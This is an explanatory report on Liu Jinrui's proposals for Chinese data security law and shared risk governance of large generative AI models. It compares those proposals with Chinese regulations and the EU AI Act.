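# Liu Jinrui on regulating data, algorithms and generative AI in China

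## Who Liu Jinrui is and which Chinese rules he writes about

Liu Jinrui (刘金瑞) is a Chinese legal scholar who writes on cybersecurity, data security and the regulation of generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text, images, sound or video. His 2021 and 2025 articles give his affiliation as the Institute of Rule of Law of the China Law Society in Beijing. In 2021 he proposed controls on the harm that can follow from combining and analysing data on a large scale. In 2025 he proposed sharing the work of managing a large AI model's risks among the companies that train it, the companies that build products on it and the people who use those products. Both proposals respond to particular Chinese laws and regulations.

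### Career and institution

In 2016 Liu was an assistant research fellow in the China Law Society's legal information department, according to the author's note to *我国网络关键基础设施立法的基本思路和制度建构*, his article on critical infrastructure in the journal Global Law Review. By the time the same journal published his article on data security, *数据安全范式革新及其立法展开* (Liu 2021), he had moved to the Society's Institute of Rule of Law and become an associate research fellow (副研究员), a rank roughly level with associate professor. *生成式大模型沿人工智能价值链的风险共治* (Liu 2025), his article on large models in Xi'an Jiaotong University's social science journal, lists the same institute but no rank.

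The China Law Society (中国法学会) is the official national association of China's legal scholars and practitioners, and works under the leadership of the Communist Party. It also funds research, and one of its ministerial-level grants paid for Liu Jinrui's 2025 article. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) is a separate state research academy with its own Institute of Law. The two are easy to confuse because their people attend the same events and publish in the same places. Liu Jinrui has published in Global Law Review, which has close ties to CASS, but publishing there does not make someone a CASS scholar. The journal's editors and the CASS Institute of Law jointly held a conference on legal reform in June 2014. A report of that conference by another scholar, Liu Zhenyu, in *将法治进行到底*, lists the China Law Society and the CASS institutes as separate participants.

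### From American cybersecurity to large models

Liu's three long articles all give his affiliation as the China Law Society, and the notes to the first two cite shorter pieces under his name, so it is fairly safe to treat them all as one man's work. The earliest of these shorter pieces, from a telecoms trade journal in 2011, is about how to control audiovisual content once telephone, broadcasting and internet networks merge. In a 2013 survey in the Beihang Law Review, he traced the development of American cybersecurity policy, and in a 2014 article in Jinan University's journal, he looked for lessons in the bills then before Congress.

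Liu drew on this reading in his 2016 article, which went through the second draft of China's Cybersecurity Law almost clause by clause while the legislature was considering it. He focused on critical infrastructure, which includes power, transport, finance, telecoms and other systems whose failure would endanger national or public security. The United States, he wrote, protected such systems largely through executive orders, voluntary standards and the sharing of threat information between government and industry, because Congress had never passed a general statute. He argued that China should go further and make its standards compulsory for private operators. But he wanted the category kept narrow, and suggested leaving out small firms and ordinary commercial IT products so that the burden would fall only where security was at stake.

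Liu advised against the draft's term "critical information infrastructure", which he thought would mislead readers into supposing that the law covered only telecoms and IT. He remarked that it is hard to call a nuclear power station information infrastructure. The legislature kept the term. He also wanted the list of protected facilities to stay secret, since publishing it would show attackers what to target, and he proposed a clause allowing countermeasures against foreign cyberattacks, including technical counterattack and economic sanctions. The law as passed lets the authorities freeze the assets of foreigners who seriously damage critical infrastructure. This resembles Liu's proposal, but that is weak evidence that he influenced the law, and he himself pointed to a 2015 American executive order that already did much the same.

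Two ideas in Liu's 2016 article matter for his later work. He divided network security into the security of systems and the security of content, and complained that the draft included too little about content. Few Western treatments of cybersecurity would include content. Liu thought information hostile to the country's values could itself threaten security and social stability, and he wanted the law to cover real-name registration, content ratings and the deletion of information. He also argued that the state should treat companies as collaborators as well as objects of regulation. A company that met compulsory standards and shared information about threats would get some protection from liability. For example, if hackers caused a large data leak at such a company, it might not have to pay punitive damages to consumers.

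His next pieces came out as the government drafted new rules. In April 2017, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, published draft measures on security checks for personal information and important data leaving China, and Liu wrote a two-page comment on them in an information security journal. In August 2020, he compared Chinese and American cybersecurity review in the newspaper *中国社会科学报*. In these reviews, a government examines IT products and services for national security risks. The 2021 article came out while the Data Security Law was still a draft, and extended his work from network security to how people use data.

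Liu wrote the 2025 article after China's rules on generative AI had taken effect, so he was criticising an existing regime. He compared it with the European Union's AI Act, whereas he had earlier used American law. He still describes a foreign system, identifies what is missing in China's and proposes additions.

### Laws, regulations and measures

Chinese rules have different ranks, which are not clear from their English names. The National People's Congress, the legislature, and its Standing Committee pass laws (法律). The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations (行政法规), which rank below laws. Ministries and agencies such as the CAC issue departmental rules, which rank below both and usually have "measures" (办法) or "provisions" (规定) in their titles. Departmental rules are binding, but they must stay within the laws and regulations above them, and agencies have less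 power to create new penalties through them.

The ranking has practical effects. When the CAC published draft regulations on critical information infrastructure in July 2017, the law firm Han Kun noted in its commentary *CII，网安法核心制度重磅落地* that most of the other texts implementing the Cybersecurity Law were departmental rules or recommended standards. These regulations would come from the State Council, which the firm took as a measure of their importance. The government did not release the final text until August 2021, according to *Critical Information Infrastructure Security Protection Regulations* (2021), a translation by DigiChina, a Stanford University project.

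| Rule | Who issued it | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | Standing Committee of the legislature | 1 June 2017 |
| Data Security Law | Standing Committee of the legislature | 1 September 2021 |
| Critical infrastructure regulations | State Council | 1 September 2021 |
| Personal Information Protection Law | Standing Committee of the legislature | 1 November 2021 |
| Recommendation algorithm provisions | CAC and three other departments | 1 March 2022 |
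| Deep synthesis provisions | CAC and two other departments | 10 January 2023 |
| Interim Measures on generative AI | CAC and six other departments | 15 August 2023 |

The Cybersecurity Law sets basic security duties for network operators and stricter ones for operators of critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure operators must keep important data collected in China inside the country and pass a security assessment before sending any of it abroad. An amendment in force since 1 January 2026 added an article on AI, which promises support for research and calls for ethical rules and closer monitoring of risk.

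The Data Security Law regulates data, whether or not it concerns a person, while the Cybersecurity Law focuses on networks. Under the Data Security Law, the authorities grade data by importance and place heavier duties on anyone handling "important data" (重要数据). While the law was in draft, Liu proposed defining important data as data that is not a state secret but could seriously harm national or public security if it leaked, or if someone combined and analysed it.

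The Personal Information Protection Law is closer to what Europeans call data protection. Wang Qinghua's *个人信息权的体系化解释* lists the rights it gives individuals, including the rights to see, copy, correct and delete information about themselves and to move it to another service. Scholars disagree about how far individual rights explain the law. Mei Xiaying argues in *社会风险控制抑或个人权益保护* that the law also serves to control risks to society, and that reading it only in terms of private interests would crowd out this public purpose. In 2021 Liu separated the two concerns. He left personal dignity to the law, which was still to come, and treated a very large collection of personal data as a matter of national security.

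### Rules for algorithms and generative AI, and what filing means

The three rules that deal most directly with AI are all departmental rules. The first covers recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which videos, news or goods a person sees. It requires services to let users turn off recommendations based on their personal characteristics. The deep synthesis provisions cover the use of AI to create or alter text, images, voices and video, and require a visible label where the result could mislead the public.

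The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services apply to services that generate content for the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company that develops a model without offering it to the public. In *机遇与挑战｜生成式人工智能法律合规*, a lawyer's guide to compliance, Li (2024) calls them China's first regulatory document specifically for generative AI. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, take responsibility for the content their services produce and keep that content in line with "core socialist values". The Interim Measures rely mainly on higher-ranking statutes for penalties.

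The first draft, issued in April 2023, was harsher than the final July text. Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, describes the draft as heavily weighted towards control and the July text as an abrupt turn towards innovation. The draft required providers to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, whereas the final version calls for effective steps to improve its quality. The CAC issued the draft alone, but seven departments signed the July text, including the science and industry ministries and the economic planning commission.

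All three rules rely on filing (备案) by services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which include most large consumer platforms. Under the recommendation algorithm provisions, a company must give the CAC its algorithm's name, type and field of use, along with a report assessing its own risks, within ten working days of launch. The CAC checks the documents and issues a number, which the company must display. In principle, the company is notifying the state rather than applying for a licence.

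For generative AI, the Interim Measures add a security assessment, and in practice regulators also expect a company to file the model itself before opening it to the public. Because a company can fail this filing, it works much like a permit. In late August 2023, eight companies and institutions, including Baidu, ByteDance and SenseTime, launched their large models to Chinese users. Asian Legal Business described these as the first models "approved for registration" under the Interim Measures.

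### No single AI law

At the end of 2025 China still had no general law on AI. *China’s Normative Systems for Responsible AI* (Shen and Yun Liu, 2022; Yun Liu is a different scholar from Liu Jinrui) describes a shift from soft law, meaning principles and guidelines without legal force, to hard law. That shift produced a collection of separate rules, which is why *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has the plural in its title. Its case studies of self-driving cars and financial AI follow rules that began as local pilot projects and grew into national standards.

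Legal scholars have pressed for more unified AI legislation, and some have written unofficial drafts. A CASS research group published one in August 2023, and DigiChina made it available in English as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). In December 2025 Shi Jianzhong, a law professor who advises the government and is a vice president of China University of Political Science and Law, was still arguing in the Communist Party's legal newspaper for AI legislation to move forward, according to MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025). The party leadership's recommendations for the five-year plan that began in 2026 are less specific. They call for better laws, regulations and policies on AI, according to Cao's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* (2026), and the government could supply these by adding to its existing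 rules.

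## Controlling risks from data and algorithms

In the first issue of Global Law Review for 2021, while the Data Security Law was still a draft, Liu argued that existing law protected data against theft, tampering and loss but did little about harm from combining and analysing it. He called the missing protection the security of data use (数据利用安全). Much of his article explains what this protection requires and how a statute could provide it.

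### Three approaches to security

Liu divides the history of computer security into three stages, each with its own approach. Information security dates from the spread of personal computers in the 1980s and has three classic aims: confidentiality (only authorised people can see the information), integrity (nobody improperly changes or destroys it) and availability (authorised people can get it when they need it). In Chinese usage, the term also covers content, which should conform to the country's laws, values and ideology and should not harm national security or social stability. Liu calls this property legitimacy (正当性).

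Network security followed in the mid-1990s, when finance, transport and telecoms came to depend on connected systems. These systems now had to keep working as well as keep information safe. Liu therefore adds reliability, meaning a system does what its users expect, and resilience, meaning it maintains acceptable service during an attack, flood or fire.

| Approach | What it protects | Properties |
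|---|---|---|
| Information security | Information itself | Confidentiality, integrity, availability |
| | Content | Legitimacy |
| Network security | Systems | Confidentiality, integrity, reliability, resilience |
| | Information on the network | Confidentiality, integrity, availability, legitimacy |
| Data security | Data itself | Confidentiality, integrity, availability |
| | Use of data | Controllability, legitimacy |

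The only wholly new property in the table is controllability (可控性), which Liu defines as the ability to keep risk acceptable while data moves on a large scale and people combine and analyse it. He thinks the older approaches defend a boundary, such as the edge of a company's network, but modern data constantly crosses boundaries. He carries legitimacy over from content to use, since someone can analyse data securely and still use the results for a harmful purpose.

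Both properties are harder to test than the older ones. An engineer can check whether a file has changed, but deciding how much risk is acceptable requires judgement. Liu recognises that absolute security is impossible and that avoiding a risk sometimes costs too much, and he leaves much of the detail to risk assessments and technical standards. Legitimacy is also a political standard. Liu's definition could justify a ban on manipulating voters, but it could equally justify suppressing opinions the state dislikes.

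### How harmless data becomes dangerous

Liu bases his account of risk on how data becomes valuable. Drawing on the management theorist Russell Ackoff and on work by the OECD, he argues that raw data has no value in itself. It becomes valuable when someone extracts knowledge from it and uses that knowledge to make decisions, and harm can arise at either step.

The fitness app Strava illustrates the first. It published a global heat map of the exercise routes of 27 million users. In January 2018 it emerged that the map revealed the locations of American military bases in Afghanistan and elsewhere, because many soldiers used the app. One jogging route reveals little, but thousands around the same perimeter in an empty desert show where a base is. Liu concludes that the sensitivity of data depends on what else people can combine it with and how they might use it.

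His main example of the second step is Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that used data on about 87 million Facebook users to work out their preferences and target political advertising at them. The danger lies in how a campaign uses a fact such as a person's worry about crime, which is not itself a security secret. Liu says the affair influenced the American presidential election. The evidence doesn't establish this, since how many votes the advertising changed is still disputed, but his argument depends only on the consultancy having tried. He also cites a warning in a 2014 report that someone could combine published papers with public genetic databases to identify who is susceptible to a virus and design one to infect a particular population.

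Liu holds that the older approach already covers some dangers involving AI. He counts it as an attack on the data itself, for instance, when someone plants false examples in the training data of a face recognition system so that it accepts their face.

### Algorithms and the prohibited-use list

A law could control these risks by restricting the movement and combination of high-risk data, or by regulating its analysis and the use of the results. Liu says much less about regulating analysis. He observes that existing rules on algorithms and automated decisions, including Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, mainly protect individuals, for instance from discrimination. They were not designed for threats to national or public security. He proposes to fill this gap mainly by listing prohibited uses, and gives one example, a ban on using data analysis and its results for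 political advertising.

Liu does not say who would keep the list or what penalties would apply. The list would not restrict any other analysis, which suits his aim of letting the digital economy grow, but it would cover only the uses its drafters foresaw. His example comes from American elections and has little direct application in China, where parties do not compete for office through advertising. He does not seem to have developed the idea in a separate article on algorithms, though a shorter piece may exist.

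China's later rules took up some of this. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires transparency in automated decisions and lets people demand an explanation when a decision seriously affects them. This is still protection for individuals, and An Jincheng (2023), in *算法透明层次论*, finds it too general to settle the important questions. The recommendation algorithm provisions of 2022 go further towards what Liu wanted. A Chinese commentary on them, which the Washington think tank CSIS published in translation, goes through their specific bans:

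- Article 10 forbids services to label users with keywords for illegal or harmful information and then recommend content on that basis.
- Article 14 forbids them to manipulate rankings, search results or lists of trending topics in order to influence public opinion online or evade regulation.
- Article 18 forbids using recommendations to get minors addicted to the internet.
- Article 21 forbids unreasonable differences in price based on a customer's preferences or buying habits.

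Article 14 is the closest to Liu's proposal, because it protects public debate as a whole and does not require that an individual be injured. But the provisions do not ban political advertising as such, and they apply only to recommendation services, so they would not cover the virus example. The drafting history also shows how hard it is to write a list of this kind. An earlier draft banned "discriminatory or biased" user labels, but the final text dropped the phrase. The commentary in the CSIS translation supports this change because the words were too vague to apply.

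### Deciding which data is important

Liu focuses mainly on controlling the data itself. He argues that analysis can produce dangerous knowledge only from sensitive, high-risk data, so a state that controls such data will also remove much of the risk from analysis. This is hard to reconcile with his own Strava example, in which the dangerous knowledge came from data that nobody had thought sensitive. He can answer that a large enough collection should itself count as important data, but then the authorities must recognise the danger before someone else does.

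Liu's definition of important data includes a test of serious harm to national or public security and also names fields where such data arises, including finance, transport, energy, health and online government. He would have the statute name the regulator for each field, so that the National Health Commission, for example, would decide which medical data is important. Companies would declare their important data, and the regulator would check the declaration. A company that failed to declare would be liable, and one that disagreed with the regulator could ask for a formal review.

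The CAC's draft export measures of 2017 had used a simpler test, requiring a security assessment before anyone sent abroad personal information on more than 500,000 people or more than 1,000 gigabytes of data. Liu accepted that the drafters were concerned about the danger of large collections, but objected that volume alone is not enough to judge risk. A small file on the debts of intelligence officers can be more dangerous than a thousand gigabytes of holiday videos. He wanted the law to account for sensitivity as well, for instance whether a collection contains health or biometric data or concerns people in security posts.

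Liu took this combination from American rules on foreign investment, which list sensitive kinds of personal data and set a threshold of one million people. But those rules can also cover a business that holds data on far fewer people if its products target security agencies or their staff. Liu's wording does not make clear whether a small but very sensitive collection would qualify.

The enacted Data Security Law uses a similar test of harm but never defines important data. Article 21 grades data by its importance to the economy and society and by the damage it would cause if someone altered, destroyed, leaked or illegally used it. A national coordination body oversees the catalogues of important data, and regions and departments draw up the detailed lists. The law also creates a stricter category, "core data", which Liu did not propose. In *The Making of Data Security Law in China*, Ding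 (2024) counts the coordination body and core data among the main changes from the earlier drafts.

The State Council's Network Data Security Regulations, in force since 1 January 2025, later defined important data. The definition refers to data in particular fields or about particular groups or regions, and to data of a certain precision and scale, so it combines quantity and sensitivity much as Liu had suggested. But the regulations also impose some of the duties for important data on anyone handling personal information on more than 10 million people, based on volume alone.

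### Duties of those who handle it

Liu wanted handlers of important data to keep risk as low as normal use allows and to take precautions in proportion to the danger. National standards would turn these principles into practical steps, with stricter requirements for government departments and more freedom for private companies. Handlers would also carry out regular risk assessments, and the law would specify how often, by whom and at whose expense. Because outside assessors would see sensitive material, he wanted the state to license them.

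The Data Security Law adopts the core of this. Handlers of important data must name a responsible person and a management body, assess their risks regularly and send the reports to the authorities. Companies that neglect these duties face fines of up to 500,000 yuan, or up to two million if they refuse to correct the problem or cause serious harm such as a large leak. The law does not set how often handlers must assess their risks, but the 2025 regulations require them to do so every year. The law also encourages testing and certification services but does not create a special licence for assessors.

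Xu Linbo and Liu Jingwei (2025), in *The Dilemma and Breakthrough in Developing a Data Security Regulatory System*, find that standards have lagged behind the legislation and are not revised fast enough to keep up with new technology, and that statutes seldom refer to them directly. These problems matter more for Liu Jinrui's scheme than for most, because a company cannot know much about what a duty to take "proportionate" measures requires until a standard spells it out.

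### Security review

Some uses of important data would be risky enough to need a national security review, and Liu considered which existing procedure should handle them. The United States had used foreign-investment review. In March 2020 President Trump ordered the Chinese company Beijing Shiji to sell StayNTouch, an American maker of hotel software, and barred it from accessing guests' data until the sale. The draft Data Security Law seemed to Liu to favor the same approach.

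He thought this was a poor model. Investment flows into a country, whereas data moves in both directions, far more often and in more complicated ways. Investment reviewers check whether a foreigner will gain control of a company, which does little to establish whether the company's systems are secure or how it will use its data. Liu also thought the standards were vague and the procedure opaque, so a government could use security as a pretext for blocking foreign competitors. He cited the American orders against TikTok and WeChat as examples of pursuing absolute security.

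Liu preferred cybersecurity review, the subject of his 2020 newspaper article. Such a review could rely on technical standards that others can verify, and the Chinese measures then in force already listed the theft, leakage or destruction of important data among the risks to consider. Using this review would also spare companies a second procedure.

Article 24 of the Data Security Law sets up a review of data handling that may affect national security, but doesn't say which procedure the review should follow. The revised Cybersecurity Review Measures, in force since February 2022, brought data handling by online platforms into cybersecurity review. They also require any platform with personal information on more than a million users to apply for review before listing its shares abroad. The result is what Liu recommended, but the case of the ride-hailing company Didi is a more obvious cause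 than his article. The CAC opened a cybersecurity review of Didi in July 2021, days after the company listed in New York, and published the draft revision of the measures about a week later.

Liu's hopes for transparency have fared worse. Article 24 makes review decisions final. When the CAC fined Didi about eight billion yuan in 2022, it said the company's data handling had seriously affected national security but declined to publish the details. When national security is at stake, a procedure based on technical standards can evidently be as opaque as investment review.

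### Sending important data abroad

Liu began with an OECD classification of four policies on data exports: no restriction, liability after the fact, transfer subject to safeguards, and transfer only with specific permission. He chose the strictest for important data, which he said should in principle stay in China, with any exception specially authorised by the regulator for the field concerned. He held that an exporter's own assessment, which the CAC's 2019 draft measures on data security seemed to rely on, could not replace an official one.

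The draft law also proposed export controls on some data, which Liu rejected as a general model for two reasons. Export control depends on licences and on customs officers who can stop goods at the border, but the internet has no customs checks. It also assesses the danger of each item separately, so it misses what a foreign recipient could learn by combining many items that look harmless. The CAC's later guide to export assessments supports the first objection. As the Shanghai newspaper 文汇报 (2024) explains, the guide counts data stored in China as exported even if someone abroad only consults it, which doesn't require anything to be shipped across the border.

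The legislature kept export control anyway, in Article 25, but only for data that counts as a controlled item, such as technical files on military goods. Important data in general goes through a security assessment under Article 31, and illegal exports can bring fines of up to ten million yuan. Under measures in force since September 2022, exporters assess their own risks and then apply to the CAC for an official assessment. This is close to Liu's rule of specific permission, but the law states no general ban, and it gives the decision to the CAC, whereas Liu would have given it to the regulator for each field.

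None of these similarities shows that Liu shaped the law. The draft he commented on already defined data security as both effective protection and lawful use, and provided for important data, security review and export control. The legislature did not make several of the changes he asked for, including those on export control and the choice of regulator.

### Free flow and the problem of vagueness

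In the same issue of the journal, Xu Ke (2021), a law professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, started from the opposite position on data exports. In *自由与安全*, he read the draft law as making free flow the basic principle and security the limit on it. He rejected the popular comparison of data with oil because oil is scarce and can be used only once, whereas many companies can use the same data, and its value fades as it ages. Hoarding data therefore brings less advantage than governments suppose. He cited an estimate that controls on cross-border data had cost China 0.55% of its GDP, though that figure covers data controls in general and does not show what a narrow rule on important data would cost.

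Liu and Xu Ke start from different positions, but their views on important data are close. Xu weighs freedom against security separately for each type of data. For important data he puts security first and allows export only once the security requirements are met. He also asks that the Chinese provider keep legal and practical control over the data after export, which is more demanding than Liu's acceptable level of risk. They differ mainly on other data. Xu wants it to flow freely under contracts, certification and liability after the fact, while Liu leaves the export of ordinary personal data to the Personal Information Protection Law.

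China's system accommodates both. Article 11 of the Data Security Law promotes the "secure and free" flow of data across borders, and regulators have added standard contracts and certification for less risky exports of personal information. But Ye Chuanxing and Yan Wenguang, in *论中国数据跨境制度的现状、问题与纾困路径*, find that the system's parts are poorly coordinated and that companies face high compliance costs. Opinion abroad has moved towards Liu's caution. Xu presented the United States as the champion of free flow, but in February 2024 President Biden ordered restrictions on the transfer of bulk sensitive personal data to "countries of concern". Zhou Hui and Yan Wenguang (2025), in *美国数据跨境监管立场转向*, describe a wider American shift towards allowing free flow only where security permits.

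Liu's whole scheme depends on identifying which data is important. Xu Ke's most telling criticism is that official drafts defined this category with phrases such as "social stability" and "public safety", which could cover almost anything. Liu's definition uses much the same phrases. Xu's alternative is only partly better, because it includes the more specific terms sovereignty and territorial integrity but also vague ones such as "the people's welfare" and other major state interests. More usefully, he suggests a procedure in which central government fixes the types of important data and regions list examples only within those types, so that a file's status does not change when it moves from one province to another.

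Liu's answer to vagueness is also procedural, with named regulators, declarations and a right to challenge a decision. But a company that is liable for failing to declare has reason to declare too much. *中国数据安全立法形势、困境与对策*, another critique of the draft law, advised the legislature not to stretch the concept of data security too far. That concern has remained since the law took effect. More than three years later, in November 2024, KPMG reported in *数据安全：护航数字经济高质量发展* that the identification of important data was still being worked out. Zhang Bo, Liu Xiaoman and Liu He (2025), in *行业性数据跨境流动治理*, found blurred levels of risk between industries and a tendency to treat too much as a security matter.

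In March 2024 the CAC stopped requiring exporters to submit data for assessment as important data unless the authorities have told them that the data is important or have published a list that includes it. Businesses no longer have to guess, which answers much of Xu Ke's objection. The change does less to address the danger that Liu started from, because a collection like Strava's would probably not have been on any list before the map appeared.

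## Sharing responsibility for large generative models

Liu's 2021 scheme puts most duties on whoever handles important data. That works less well for a large model, a general-purpose generative AI model that can support many products. One company may train the model, another adapt it and a third use the result, and each knows things the others don't. In his 2025 article, Liu proposed that these parties share the work of assessing and responding to risk according to their roles and abilities. He calls this risk co-governance (风险共治).

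### How risk moves along the value chain

Liu distinguishes five parties along the AI value chain: the providers of large models, the deployers of those models, the providers of AI systems based on them, the users of those systems, and the people those systems affect. Risks from training pass down the chain, and deployment adds new ones. Because the parties depend on one another in complicated ways and have different degrees of control, Liu concludes that they have to govern the risks together.

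This follows only if no party can manage the risks alone. The company that trains the model is the most likely to be able to, since it can change the model itself. In *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理*, Zhou Hui (2024) of the CASS Institute of Law writes that such companies have a special advantage in finding and reducing risk. But he also finds that they lack computing power for testing, have difficulty assessing risks and tend to favour their own interests.

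The following hypothetical case is this report's, not Liu's. A small firm downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run. The firm trains it further on old emergency records and sells a hospital the resulting triage tool, which suggests to nurses how urgently each patient needs a doctor.

| Liu's category | In the hospital case |
|---|---|
| Provider of the large model | The company that trained the model and published its weights |
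| Deployer of the large model | The small firm, which runs the model |
| Provider of the AI system | The small firm, which sells the triage tool |
| User | The hospital and its nurses |
| Affected person | The patient |

Suppose the tool underrates heart attacks in women, who are somewhat more likely than men to have one without chest pain. The cause could be the original training data, which only the model company has seen, or the firm's additional training, or the way the hospital's nurses enter symptoms. None of these three organizations can identify the cause alone.

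The general idea of governance by many parties did not originate with Liu. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, also recommended it in *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024). Liu says earlier research had already separated the roles in the chain and proposed transparency duties for developers, but had not explained how the parties could work together to assess and respond to risks.

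### The gap in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has one set of duties for general-purpose models and another for AI systems, which it classifies by risk. Liu objects that only providers of models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce risk along the whole chain. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use. Liu is right that no other party has a duty that broad.

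Even so, the Act shares out more of the work than his criticism suggests. It lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so the small firm would have to manage the tool's risks throughout its life, and the hospital would have to supervise the tool, monitor its performance and report serious incidents. Article 53 requires model providers to inform companies that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limits. *Yleiskäyttöisen tekoälymallin integroiminen suuririskiseen tekoälyjärjestelmään* (Pölönen, 2026) examines this duty for high-risk systems. The Commission's original 2021 proposal divided responsibility less evenly. According to *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (Pi, 2024), it left companies that adapted a model responsible even for decisions made in the model's original design.

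The hospital case shows a different weakness, which is that a company building a high-risk system on an open-source model may have to manage risks from training it knows little about. A company that publishes its model's weights under a free and open-source licence, with basic information about the model, need not prepare the Article 53 documentation for other companies unless the model has systemic risk. Article 25 separately requires the maker of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access they will provide, and its exemption for open-source suppliers does not cover general-purpose models. But a company that has simply downloaded the weights may have no supplier with whom to make that agreement.

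The duties for model providers have applied since August 2025. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed making the date depend on whether technical standards were ready, as a Fudan University report on AI ethics notes. The proposal would affect when the firm and the hospital must comply, but it does not solve the problem of the missing supplier.

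### The gap in the Interim Measures

Liu objects that China's Interim Measures mainly regulate companies offering generative AI services and do not cover providers that only supply large models. Article 2 largely supports this, since it excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or apply the technology without offering services to the public.

Article 22 narrows the gap by defining service providers to include anyone who provides the service through a programmable interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another company's model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023) gives this definition in English. A model company that rents out access through an API may therefore have to comply even though its customers build the products. How often it must do so depends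 on who counts as "the public", which Conventus Law considers uncertain. The clearest cases outside the rules are companies that license a model privately to other businesses or only publish its weights.

Zou and Zhang (2025) read the rules more broadly in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*. They hold that companies providing foundation models and companies building applications on them are all service providers with the same duties. Pi criticises the single label for another reason. A company that adds ChatGPT to its app through an API must take steps against discrimination in the choice of training data, though it has never seen the data. If the service produces illegal content, the company must also help correct the model, which it may be unable to change.

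Liu worries that upstream companies escape responsibility, while Pi worries that downstream companies carry duties they cannot perform. Both problems can exist at once, because whether the Measures apply to a company depends mainly on whether it serves the public, and little on what it controls. In the hospital case, a tool that only nurses see would probably fall outside the rules, since Han Kun reads Article 2 as excluding a company's internal use of generative AI. If the hospital put the same tool in an app for patients, the rules would probably apply. The danger of missing a heart attack could be much the same either way, although medical regulation would still apply to both.

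China's other rules apply to some upstream companies. The deep synthesis provisions have a separate category for suppliers of technical support, and require them to manage training data and check their algorithms. Pi regards the omission of this category from the Interim Measures as a step backwards. Article 7 of the Measures requires services to use foundation models from lawful sources, and a technical document of February 2024 told services relying on another company's foundation model to choose one already filed with the authorities. A model company that wants such customers therefore has a reason to file. This indirect control does little to help the hospital if the tool is for staff only.

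Later rules have not closed the gap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists labelling rules in force since September 2025 and a revised safety framework. The framework names AI agents as a risk but has not yet led to binding rules for them. The paper also finds that China still had no comprehensive AI law. The CAC's draft rules of December 2025 on human-like AI, which cover services that simulate a personality and interact emotionally with people, again apply only to services for the public.

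Qin Ruibiao (2024), a legal scholar at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, goes further than Liu. In *大模型时代生成式人工智能治理的逻辑更新与回应路径*, he argues that the Interim Measures rely on risk grading, platform responsibility and algorithm transparency, which all predate large models. A general-purpose model is hard to grade because its risk depends heavily on what people build with it. Qin proposes setting different rules for different layers of the industry, revising them more quickly and, like Liu, bringing more parties into the chain of responsibility. But he would adapt the existing framework, whereas Liu wants legislators to explore new rules for cooperation.

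Qin and Liu also place different weight on transparency. Qin treats large models' lack of transparency and explainability as a weakness that ethics governance must make up for, while two of Liu's four remedies depend directly on disclosure. The disagreement is narrower than it appears, because a company can disclose its data sources and test results even if nobody can explain why the model gave a particular answer.

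### Information duties and open release

The abstract of Liu's article mentions the four remedies only briefly, so existing laws and other scholars' proposals give a better idea of how they might work.

Liu first proposes that the law specify what information providers of large models must supply. The AI Act offers a starting point, since the documentation it requires for downstream companies covers a model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements and training data. Pi discusses a draft of the Act that also required model providers to record risks they could not remove. In the hospital case, the model company might disclose that it had never tested the model on emergency patients, or that the model's medical data came mostly from textbooks. The small firm would then know what to test before selling the tool.

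The duty could fail even if the model company is honest. The company may not know that anyone is using its model for triage, so it cannot describe every relevant weakness. It may also withhold useful details as trade secrets. A long document listing every conceivable risk would satisfy a regulator but might not help a firm with three engineers.

Liu's remedy includes rules for releasing models under an open-source licence. Such rules matter because many users run open models on their own machines. In *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, Li Jiaying and Xu Rongyuan of the law firm Guantao describe universities setting up their own copies of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, including one at Zhejiang University that supports several AI agents. If a company publishes a model's weights and runs a public chatbot, the Interim Measures apply to the chatbot, but they do not specify what the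 company must tell people who download the weights.

The simplest rule would require the company to publish its documentation with the weights. Everyone who downloads the model could then use the same document, without a contract. Pi suggests a stricter method, in which the developer gives access to security researchers and a small group of others, and fixes what they find before releasing the model widely. This is more useful for open models than for a chatbot, because the company can correct its own chatbot later but cannot replace every downloaded copy of an open model.

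Legislators would also have to decide which models count as open. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Open-Source AI* (2025), which proposes an initiative for "responsible" open-source AI, reports that people disagree about the definition. Some developers publish weights under licences that restrict commercial use. If the duties applied only to models under strictly open-source licences, these developers could avoid them while releasing models that were just as easy to copy.

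### Joint assessment of high-risk uses

Liu's second remedy is a joint risk assessment when someone deploys a large model for a high-risk purpose. In the hospital case, the hospital would define what the tool is for and how many mistakes would be acceptable. The firm would run the tool on past cases and compare its advice with what happened to the patients. The model company would answer questions about training data and earlier tests. Suppose the tool missed 3% of urgent cases overall but 12% of those involving women without chest pain. The hospital could refuse the tool, or require a nurse to assess these patients without it until the firm had corrected the problem.

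Two Chinese research groups have developed assessment methods that start from how an organisation uses a model. Wei Guanghui and colleagues (2026), in *基于业务场景的大模型安全风险评估体系研究*, consider the model's security, the kinds of data it handles and its role in the business. They tried their method in the power industry. Li Zewei, Qi Jiayin and Fang Binxing (2025), in *生成式人工智能系统的安全风险评估框架构建研究*, tried theirs on AI that assists doctors, an exploratory application that drew attention to the risk from informal use. If nurses also asked a chatbot on their phones, an assessment of the triage tool that covered only the approved software would miss this risk.

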